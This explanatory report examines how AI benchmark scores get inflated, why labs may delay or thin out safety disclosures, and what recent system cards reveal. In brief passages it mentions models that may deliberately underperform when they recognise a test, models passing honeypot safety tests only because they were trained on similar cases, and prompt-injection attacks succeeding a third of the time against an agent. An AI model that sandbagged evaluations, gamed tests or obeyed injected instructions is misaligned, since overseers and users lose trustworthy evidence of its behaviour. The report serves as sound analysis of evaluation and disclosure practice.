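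In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also looked for models that developers were testing under false names before release, partly by asking the models who had made them. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants leading up to the release of Llama 4. Developers could see each variant's rating, release one variant and never publish the other ratings.

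This inflates scores even if every variant is equally good. Suppose that each variant's rating is its true quality plus chance variation with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The expected rating of the best of $n$ variants is then too high by

$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \, dx,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The integral is the average of the largest of $n$ random draws. With a standard deviation of 10 points it gives these results:

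| Variants tested | Expected exaggeration of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 100 | 25 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models under different names. The copies' ratings differed by 17 points, and several other models ranked between them.

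In practice the variants differ in quality, so choosing the best one is partly good engineering. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-rated of 27 variants should score about 28 points above the average, half from better quality and half from luck. An outsider who knows only the winning score can't estimate this split, because that requires knowing the number of variants and the spread of their ratings.

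The study found other advantages for large companies. Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. To measure the effect of such data, the researchers trained a small model on different mixtures. The share of comparisons it won on a test that resembles the site's requests rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. Its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not improve, so the extra training seems to have taught it little besides what Arena's visitors like.

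Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 shows what a company can do with that kind of knowledge. Meta advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which put the model in second place, and noted that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version". The version people could download was different, and it ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customized to appeal to human voters. It published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could see the chatty, emoji-filled answers that had won, and it changed its policies to prevent a repeat. The 30-place gap had little to do with chance, since Meta had entered a model with a different style.

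LMArena disputed much of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It replied that any developer could test models privately, that it had published its policy on such tests the year before, and that votes cast after release correct a lucky early rating. The last point is a good but partial answer to the selection effect. If the released model keeps collecting votes, its rating should drift back to its true level. But launch-day headlines use the early rating, and new votes don't remove an advantage gained by tuning a model to the voters' taste.

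The researchers had asked LMArena to limit the number of private variants and stop developers from withdrawing results. LMArena refused to publish scores for unreleased models, saying the public could not test them. It was more receptive to changing how often each model appears in contests.

### Questions the model has seen before

Train-test overlap can inflate a score without anyone choosing to cheat. Benchmark questions circulate on websites, in papers and in code repositories, and developers collect training text from all of these. A model that has seen a question with its answer may reproduce the answer without being able to solve similar problems. Suppose that a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions by itself, that a fifth of the questions were in its training data and that it gets 95% of those right. Its score will be

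$$0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 95\% = 67\%.$$

Seven points is more than the gap between first and second place in many launch tables.

One way to measure the effect of overlap between test questions and training data is to write new questions of the same kind. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Their paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, reported that some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Models that were better at reciting the old problems tended to have larger drops. The strongest models of the time showed little sign of the effect, so overlap doesn't account for their progress.

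Keeping the questions secret helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. ARC Prize keeps some of its puzzles off the internet, yet *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes "new forms of benchmark contamination" in leading models. A model can learn a benchmark's format and typical tricks from the public examples, then do better on the hidden puzzles than on equally hard puzzles of an unfamiliar type.

Only developers can search their training data for test questions, unless they release it. *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (Zhang et al., 2024) surveyed 30 developers and found that only nine either published figures on overlap or released training data that would let others calculate them.

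### Does the benchmark measure what its name suggests?

Even a fair score on a clean benchmark may not mean much. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences in the field for construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure broad qualities, such as reasoning or safety, that had no agreed definition. Only 16% of the papers compared models using statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, which readers need to tell whether one model really beat another.

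Scoring rules can also fail in simple ways. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) examined tests in which a model completes tasks by taking actions. One of them, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline. Some of the requests are impossible, so the right response is to leave the records unchanged, and the paper found that a program that did nothing scored 38%. It also found that a widely used programming benchmark had too few checks to catch some incorrect solutions.

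Benchmark makers have responded with more realistic tests. FrontierCode measures whether a project would accept the code, which is closer to what an employer cares about than whether the code passes a few automatic checks. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance work. Vonk reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on it, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1. A gain that large on realistic work is hard to attribute to a favorable setting or a lucky run.

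### Records set by unreleased models

Outsiders can rerun a test on a released model, but they could not do so when OpenAI announced a result from an experimental model in July 2025. OpenAI said the model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. It had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42, without tools and within the human time limits. Three former medalists graded the answers for OpenAI, which put the proofs online. OpenAI's researchers said little about the model except that it was a general-purpose reasoning model and that the company did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. OpenAI published no system card with the announcement.

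Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, and the Olympiad's graders had confirmed it. Google disclosed somewhat more about its method, saying that the model explored several lines of reasoning in parallel and that Google had given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems. On August 1 Google released a faster, weaker variant to subscribers and reported in its model card that the variant had reached an early-warning level for knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The public learned of the mathematical record eleven days before it could read about that risk. The delay probably did little harm, since few people outside Google could use the model in the meantime.

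The results of autumn 2026 were far more important, and many of them were also easier to verify. In *The Mathocalypse*, computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) described OpenAI's October 6 release of proofs of several major open problems. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. OpenAI supplied that proof in a form that a program called Lean can check line by line. Anyone can run the check without trusting OpenAI or knowing anything about the model, so none of the choices behind a benchmark score can inflate the result. For the same reason, the proof doesn't show how large the model is, what it learned from or whether it could assist with an attack.

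Anthropic followed on November 30 with four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, attributed them to an internal Claude model. On December 2 Google DeepMind posted two papers in number theory. According to Radar Digital, a team of AI agents produced them using an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from a mathematician. Both descriptions give the model's family but not its exact version. A model card for a released Gemini 4 model would cover a different version, which may have different abilities.

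Anthropic's papers got a safety review from a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which assessed whether the new attack broke current American standards and found that it did not. That review covered the danger of the result, not what else the model could do, which a dangerous-capability test would assess. Developers normally publish the results of those tests in a system card when they release a model. A lab can announce a theorem without releasing a model, so the announcement may come without a system card.

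A lab can avoid this gap by holding a result back until the model is ready. Before launching Fable 5.2, Anthropic used it to solve two open problems in black-hole physics and to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported both results on launch day, when the system card was also available.

Outsiders can also examine a model before its release. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recorded its observations of an early version of Mythos 5.2 on September 23, almost seven weeks before the launch. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Before the launch, METR also published a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic that covered this version, but identified it only as "Model 3 Early".

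## Why might rewarding records reduce what labs publish about safety?

Customers, investors and journalists use capability scores to compare models, so a lab gains by publishing good ones. Publishing a bad safety result can help someone sue the lab. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* uses this contrast to explain why companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities. Of the 13 companies it covered, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results at release.

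A lab could both set records and report on safety, so unequal rewards don't prove that records crowd out safety reporting. Economic models suggest three ways they might. The lab may have too little time for both, it may expect few people to notice missing safety details, or it may worry about how rivals will react. The calculations below use invented numbers, so they show the direction of each effect but not its size.

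### Too little time for both

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the paper's model, rewarding test scores can cause this neglect if the two kinds of teaching compete for the same effort.

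Now replace the teacher with a lab. Let $e_1$ be its effort on records and $e_2$ its effort on safety reporting, with rewards $b_1$ and $b_2$ for each unit of effort. Suppose that the effort costs the lab

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(e_1^2 + e_2^2) + k\,e_1 e_2.$$

If $k$ is positive, work on one task makes the other more costly. The lab adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more equals the cost of a little more:

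$$b_1 = e_1 + k e_2, \qquad b_2 = e_2 + k e_1.$$

Solving these two equations for safety reporting gives

$$e_2 = \frac{b_2 - k b_1}{1 - k^2}.$$

In the table, the reward for safety reporting stays at 4 throughout.

| Reward for records | Effort on records ($k=0.5$) | Effort on safety reporting ($k=0.5$) | Effort on safety reporting ($k=0$) | Effort on safety reporting ($k=-0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
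| 4 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 5.33 | 1.33 | 4 | 9.33 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 10.67 |

When $k$ is 0.5, doubling the reward for records triples the effort labs put into them and ends safety reporting, even though the reward for safety reporting hasn't changed. When $k$ is zero, raising the reward for records has no effect on safety reporting, and when $k$ is negative, it increases safety reporting.

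The argument depends on the sign of $k$, which could be positive or negative. In the last weeks before a launch it is probably positive, because the same engineers, chips and senior reviewers are needed for both tasks. But some of the work overlaps. The software that runs a model through a hacking benchmark such as ExploitBench also helps the lab find out how dangerous the model is. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding the measurable task becomes more attractive when the two tasks make each other easier.

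They also described how to reduce the conflict by putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. A lab does something like this when it gives a separate safety team its own staff and computing budget. That should bring $k$ closer to zero, though both teams still work towards the same launch date.

If rewarding records has this effect, a lab should publish a less detailed or later safety report for a record-setting model than for a routine one. The difference should be largest at small labs, where the same few people do everything.

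Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits AI labs poorly in one respect, because in the model an employer chooses the rewards. In some versions the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, since any bonus would pull effort away from work that nobody can measure. No one can do that for AI labs. Customers, investors, governments and the press all reward records, and none of them can stop records from bringing prestige. The model also holds the lab's costs fixed, whereas a real record may bring in money that pays for more safety staff. That could offset some of the crowding out, at least by the next release.

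### Few people notice the gap

There is a well-known argument that labs would publish nearly everything voluntarily. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated it with a seller of boxed apples who may be vague about how many are in a box but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. Even a monopolist therefore does best to state the true number.

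Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but can't misreport them. In the case of AI, suppose the quality of labs' safety results is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If no lab published its results, outsiders would assume each lab was average, at 0.5, so every lab above 0.5 would want to publish. Outsiders would then lower their estimate of the silent labs to 0.25, and labs above 0.25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unraveling, would continue until only the very worst had nothing to gain by publishing.

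In real markets, voluntary disclosure often stops before every company takes part. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) gives the example of voluntary nutrition labels, which makers of healthier foods tend to use and makers of unhealthy ones often don't.

Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, offered an explanation in 1983: disclosure has a cost. Call it $c$, and let $w$ be the weight that a lab's audience puts on safety. A lab that publishes gets $wq - c$. If all labs below some level $t$ keep quiet, outsiders treat each of them as average for that group, so silence is worth $w \times t/2$. A lab exactly at $t$ is indifferent between the two:

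$$wt - c = \frac{wt}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{2c}{w}.$$

With a cost of 0.2 and a weight of 1, the 40% of labs with the worst results don't publish. If the weight falls to 0.5, that share rises to 80%. At a weight of 0.4 or below, no lab publishes.

The labs that change their behavior are those of respectable but not outstanding quality. For a lab with a quality of 0.7, publishing is clearly worthwhile when the weight is 1. When the weight is 0.5, outsiders assume silent labs have a quality of 0.4, and correcting that impression is worth only $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ to the lab, less than the cost of publishing. As more good labs stop publishing, silence also becomes weaker evidence of a bad result.

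Attention to records could lower $w$. A customer who buys whichever model tops the table gives no weight to safety, and a news story about a record has limited room for anything else. In Milgrom's analysis of limited attention, if a buyer can absorb only three facts out of ten, the salesman can do best by presenting the three most favorable, even when disclosure costs nothing. Milgrom's buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of the three, but a hurried reader of a launch page may not be so careful. Some records probably raise $w$, though, since a perfect score on a hacking test is a good reason to ask about safeguards.

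The cost can include staff time, lawsuits and help to competitors. Some of these costs may shrink after a launch. In slides on Verrecchia's paper, Zhu points out that a falling cost lowers the bar for disclosure and could help explain why companies report some numbers late. Suppose that the cost drops from 0.2 at launch to 0.1 three months later, with the weight at 0.5. The bar drops from 0.8 to 0.4. Labs above 0.8 publish on launch day, labs between 0.4 and 0.8 publish late, and the rest never do. (This treats the two dates as separate decisions. A cleverer audience might already hold the delay against a lab at launch.)

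According to *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001), Verrecchia later showed that more precise information doesn't have to be as favorable for a company to disclose it, because withholding it does the company more harm. AI safety tests often lack an agreed pass mark. If readers can't tell a good result from a bad one, a lab loses little by leaving it out.

The simple version of this theory assumes that outsiders know the lab has a result. For AI they often don't, and that makes a large difference. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test is sometimes inconclusive, so a seller with bad news can stay silent and pass as one with no news. For example, suppose that half of all labs have no safety results, that those labs are no better or worse on average than the others, and that publishing is free. The bar $t$ is then the quality that outsiders assign to a silent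 lab:

$$t = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5t \times t/2}{0.5 + 0.5t}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41.$$

About 41% of the labs that have results hide them, and 71% of all labs stay silent. Unraveling, in which labs disclose because readers would take silence as a sign of bad results, fails here even though disclosure is free.

Grossman also limited his argument to claims that a buyer can easily check after the sale. Anyone can count apples, but few customers can check whether a lab tried hard to make its model misbehave, so a lab could run a weak test and publish the reassuring result. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists a similar choice, between real disclosure and window-dressing, as a question its simulation of the AI industry could address, but it does not simulate that choice.

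A competitor's report could lead a lab to publish either more or less about safety. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) studied several senders who inform one audience. Under some conditions, when disclosure is costly, more disclosure by one sender leads another to reveal less. When concealment is costly, it can lead the other to reveal more. In *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey of disclosure research, Verrecchia (2001) wrote that the field had no unifying theory, only highly stylized models that each examine a small part of the subject.

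### Rivals may speed up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, $e$, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind a rival's success, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

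Armstrong and his co-authors asked what happens as the teams learn more about each other. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Skill matters a lot, high enmity ($\mu=3$, $e=1$) | Skill matters little, moderate enmity ($\mu=0.5$, $e=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 15% | 78% |
| Every team's capability | 30% | 67% |

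In a model of an AI race where capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity between teams ($e$), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, a strong team feels secure enough to be careful, and only a weak one neglects safety. The winner is then careless only if every team is weak, which is unlikely if capabilities vary widely.

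Record announcements reveal each team's capabilities to its rivals, which moves the teams from the middle row of the table towards the bottom one. The risk then doubles in the high-enmity case but falls in the other, so Armstrong and colleagues did not show that publicity is always harmful. Risk was lowest in both cases when no team knew its own or its rivals' capabilities, but labs that compete for benchmark records will not return to that state.

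This model covers whether labs take precautions but not whether they publish them. Applying it to release documents requires the further assumption that a lab that skips safety tests will have no results to report. The model also assumes a single finish line. In practice, labs overtake each other every few months, and losing the top place on a leaderboard is embarrassing but survivable for a company.

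*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical market size, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has a negative expected value. This suggests that larger prizes, which include prestige, can be dangerous in themselves. However, *The Selfish Moratorium*, which summarizes the 2026 paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argues that racing is not always a country's best strategy, and that under some conditions a moratorium would serve its own interests.

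Information about rivals can also do some good. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, companies would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. Because they can't monitor each other perfectly, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to quit. A safety report might therefore be useful if it shows that a rival has held back, even if a record announcement is dangerous because it shows the rival's progress.

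*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Haotian Ding, 2026) comes closest to addressing publication. (A different Ding studied Chinese language models with Xiao.) In its model, a lab has solid evidence that its AI has a dangerous ability. A public warning lets defenders prepare, for instance by patching software. But a rival can also take the warning as a sign that the lab is ahead, because advanced projects produce more of these findings. The rival may then speed up its own research, which would hurt a lab with a valuable lead the most.

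In Ding's numerical example, a warning is worth 4 to the lab. Preparing it costs anything from 0 to 12, depending on the case. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 3 and any other lab loses 1. The rival speeds up after 60.6% of warnings, so an advanced lab will issue one only if preparing it costs less than

$$4 - 0.606 \times 3 \approx 2.18.$$

For other labs the limit is 3.39. As a result, 18% of advanced labs with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of the others. The rival doesn't speed up every time because, if it did, so many advanced labs would keep quiet that chasing the rest wouldn't be worthwhile.

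Rewarding labs for issuing warnings leads more of them to publish, but it can also make accidents more likely. If the value of a warning rises from 4 to 7, the shares that publish rise to 33% and 50%, but the rival now speeds up after every warning. Overall, the warnings go from slightly reducing the risk of an accident to increasing it. Ding finds that a confidential channel to defenders works better. When one is added to the original example, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. About a third of the advanced labs that report then do so confidentially, so a result missing from a system card may still have reached people who can act on it.

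Ding deliberately leaves direct capability reports out of the model, so the warning is the rival's only clue. The model therefore fits record announcements poorly, because they already show rivals how advanced the lab is. Once a lab has advertised its progress, a safety warning reveals little more, and the lab loses most of the model's reason for withholding it. This reasoning extends the model in a way Ding doesn't, and it implies that labs that publicize records should be freer to publish dangerous findings than labs that keep their progress secret.

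Ding's opening example resembles that case. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and published a summary of the model's benchmark results with the warning. OpenAI soon expanded its own program of restricted access to cybersecurity tools, though the program had been running since February. Ding concludes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

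### Where the predictions differ

The models disagree about who leaves things out, and about whether the missing results exist at all.

| Question | Multitask model | Disclosure models | Armstrong and colleagues' race | Ding's warning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which labs omit most? | Those whose launch and safety work share staff | Those with the worst results, plus middling ones if readers care little about safety | Weak labs if capabilities are secret; close rivals if they are public | The most advanced |
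| Does the lab have the missing result? | Often not | Usually yes | No | Yes |
| How does a bigger record affect the safety report? | It makes the report thinner or later if $k$ is positive | It makes the report thinner if it distracts readers from safety | It makes the report thinner if a rival is close behind | It removes one reason for silence |

A little evidence on the first row comes from outside the models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that developers who fall behind behave less safely, as weak teams do in Armstrong's race when capabilities are secret. This is compatible with Ding's concern about labs that have done the tests, because a lab that is behind could skip a test that the leader runs and keeps secret.

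The release checklist items that take the least work to report help distinguish the multitask model from the disclosure models. A lab already knows its model's parameter count and base model, so time pressure can't explain leaving them out. The lab may instead be withholding them because they would help a competitor or make a record look less impressive. Missing outside tests are harder to interpret, because outside testing takes a lot of work and may also produce bad news.

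The results in late safety reports could also help show why labs delay them. If staff were busy with the launch, late results should be about as good on average as those published on time. If labs wait until disclosure would hurt them less, late results should be worse. Comparing the two groups would require tests that different labs run in the same way, and those are still rare.

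## What do American release documents disclose?

The best-known American developers publish a lot about what their models might do wrong but very little about how they built them. The table below compares one well-documented release each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) against the release checklist. A dash means no finding either way.

| Checklist item | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 | Google: Gemini 4 Argon | Meta: Muse Spark | xAI: Grok 4.20 |
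|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parameters | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2. Training compute | Number of GPUs only | No | No | No | No |
| 3. Training data | Broad description | No datasets named | No datasets named | No datasets named | No datasets named |
| 4. Base model | Own model | Own model, shared with Mythos 5 | Own model | Own model | Own model |
| 5. Capability scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
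| 6. Evaluation settings | Partly, in footnotes | Partly, with a later correction | Partly, on a separate page | – | – |
| 7. Dangerous-capability results | Yes, some with thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 8. Outside testing | Yes, with its limits | Yes | Yes, in three risk areas | – | – |
| 9. Safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10. Safety results by launch | Yes | Yes | By the wider release | – | – |

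All five companies have since released newer models. OpenAI now has GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, and xAI released its newer flagship in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

The first three rows are nearly empty. All five models are closed, so outsiders can't count the parameters. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Anthropic's model as undisclosed. OpenAI came closest to giving a figure for compute by disclosing a number of GPUs.

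Musk is more willing than his rivals to talk about model size. When he announced that SpaceX and Tesla had begun private tests of Grok 4.5, Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reported that the system was built on a model with 1.5 trillion parameters. Without the number of active parameters or training tokens, readers can't work out the training compute from that figure.

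The companies disclose far more about danger. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate assessments for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each, Google compares the model with "critical capability levels", the points at which it thinks a model could enable severe harm without extra protection. The report covers independent outside testing for all three kinds of misuse. In the weapons section, Google also considers whether the model recognized that it was being tested and did badly on purpose, in which case a low score would not be evidence of safety. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although some parts of it are becoming automated.

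### What counts as launch day

The last item on the checklist is harder to judge when a company releases a model in stages. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave Astra first to customers in a program called Daybreak. OpenAI published the card the same day, so most people could read about the risks before they could use the model.

Google first showed Argon to a few cybersecurity partners on September 30, according to Mills's *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026). It published its safety post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), on October 13, and the model card has the same date. The two-week delay seems reasonable, since letting defenders try a model first is itself a precaution.

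Anthropic published the card for Fable 5 on launch day, June 9, and referred readers to it from its launch page, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. According to the page's short alignment summary, Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behavior, such as deception or helping a user do harm, similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Two days later Anthropic corrected the card and credited the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, with contributing to one of the virology tests. Small corrections like this are a good sign, because readers can see what changed.

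OpenAI's changes to the Astra card on September 9 were more substantial. OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. It also explained how one "honeypot" test, which tempts a model to misbehave, related to the training and to an earlier attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI's own models had been involved in that attack. These details matter because a model trained on situations like those in a safety test may pass the test without behaving any better elsewhere.

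People who read only OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* would have missed this. The overview describes Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests and handles unsafe ones better. It links to the full card, but is much shorter and probably has many more readers.

### Why length is a poor measure

Anthropic's card for Fable 5 has 319 pages. Google's Argon report has more than 90 pages, whereas its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in April 2025, had six. The 22 cards that Campsie and colleagues collected average about 21,600 words.

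Even specialists don't read all of this. A regular reviewer of system cards on the forum LessWrong wrote, in a post also called *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that with a card this long you eventually have to say "okay sure" and skip things. The reviewer skipped a lot of material that had hardly changed since the cards for three earlier Claude models. This repetition makes a document longer without telling regular readers anything new, though someone reading their first card may need it.

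Page counts can also be a poor guide to what worries a company. The Argon report spends 15 pages on harmful manipulation and seven on cyberattacks. The comparison with Google's critical capability levels takes 11 pages for manipulation and two for cyberattacks. Yet Google showed the model to cybersecurity partners first, so it is unlikely to have considered cyberattacks the smaller concern. Perhaps the manipulation tests needed more explanation.

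A short table in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model almost never complied with harmful requests in a chat, even when users tried to trick it. When it worked as an agent, using tools to take actions, it complied with harmful tasks 30% of the time. Attackers who hid instructions in material the model was reading succeeded 33% of the time. xAI could have published only the chat results, but it also included these two unflattering ones.

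*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It proposes that an outside reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. This is a better standard than length. Without that reasoning, the reader gets a summary of the company's judgment and has to trust it.

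A reader can take the first of these steps with the virology result in the Astra card, because OpenAI published its threshold with the score. The reader knows that the model has passed a level that OpenAI takes seriously and can then ask about the safeguards. Mowshowitz could not find such a threshold in Anthropic's biology results for Mythos 5.2, and without one a reader can't tell whether the model has passed a level that Anthropic takes seriously.

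In *Scaling how we build and test advanced AI*, Meta promises to publish the reasons for its deployment decisions along with its results, and to explain where its tests fell short. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that using the model in Meta's own assistant presents "acceptable levels of residual risks". That conclusion covers only one product and would not automatically hold if Meta let other companies build on the same model.

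### Four late or missing cards in 2025

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, to its highest-paying subscribers on February 2, 2025. OpenAI published the system card 23 days later, as it extended the tool to more customers. In the card, OpenAI said it had tested Deep Research for safety before the first release. It also disclosed that, according to several biology tests, its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

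Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and advertised it as its most intelligent model. On April 2 it told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) noted that Google still had not published a model card a week later. The public could already use the model, but a Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available.

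Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, 22 days after releasing the model. In the card, Google promised a technical report once the model family was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, called the information on safety tests "meager", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. Google told the magazine that the suggestion it had broken its commitments was inaccurate.

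Google's Gemini team published the longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), that summer. It opens with the model's state-of-the-art scores in coding and reasoning. Further on, Google reported that the model had reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks, though not the critical level. In August, a group of British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust over the delay. Google replied in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

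OpenAI took a different position on GPT-4.1, which it released to developers on April 14, 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would be no system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This was defensible because OpenAI had stronger models at the time, but it had also advertised a gain of 21 percentage points over GPT-4o on a well-known programming test. A month later, OpenAI published some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page, where it tracks measures such as harmful answers and resistance to tricks. These results are useful to a business choosing a model, but they don't measure dangerous capabilities.

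xAI had the longest delay. Musk presented Grok 4 on July 9 as the world's most capable model, but its model card is dated August 20, six weeks later. In the meantime, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, competitors that usually published cards for their own models, publicly criticized xAI for publishing nothing about safety. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, denied that the company had skipped dangerous-capability tests. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) begins with the model's "new state-of-the-art performance across challenging academic and industry benchmarks". It also reports that the model did better than human experts on some biology tests, and describes filters meant to block dangerous requests.

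All of these releases except GPT-4.1 turned out to have results that would worry a careful reader. Cards published on time in the same months had similar findings, so this pattern doesn't show that labs delayed bad news. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported on launch day that it could not rule out the model giving serious help with biological or chemical weapons, and it turned on stronger safeguards. Leading models were becoming more dangerous that year. Three late cards are also too few to show whether late results are worse than those published on time.

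OpenAI and Google both said they had tested before release, and xAI's adviser said the same of xAI. If that is true, the companies had at least some results at launch and published them late, rather than postponing the testing itself.

### "Pro" versions and other modes that think harder

A developer can get better answers from a finished model by having it work on several at once and then combining them or choosing the best. OpenAI sells this as a "Pro" version. In the system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI explained that GPT-5 Pro was the same model as GPT-5 Thinking, run with this extra computing. OpenAI treated the safety results for GPT-5 Thinking as strong proxies for Pro and did not rerun the tests. It has also sold Pro versions of several later models.

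The argument is sensible for some risks. How often a model refuses harmful requests probably changes little if it drafts several answers instead of one. The argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because more attempts can raise a model's score. On SRE-Bench, for example, three extra attempts raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about 13 percentage points. A Pro version wouldn't gain all of that, since it has to recognize which of its attempts succeeded, but even half that gain could take a model past a threshold.

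Other companies have published separate documents for modes that use extra reasoning. Google has a card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and its early warning about weapons came from that separate assessment. In June 2026, Meta followed its Muse Spark report with the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a mode in which several agents work together. Meta tested the mode for chemical and biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks, and found that the extra reasoning did not move the model to a higher risk level. OpenAI expected the same of GPT-5 Pro and may well have been right, but Meta had test results to support its conclusion.

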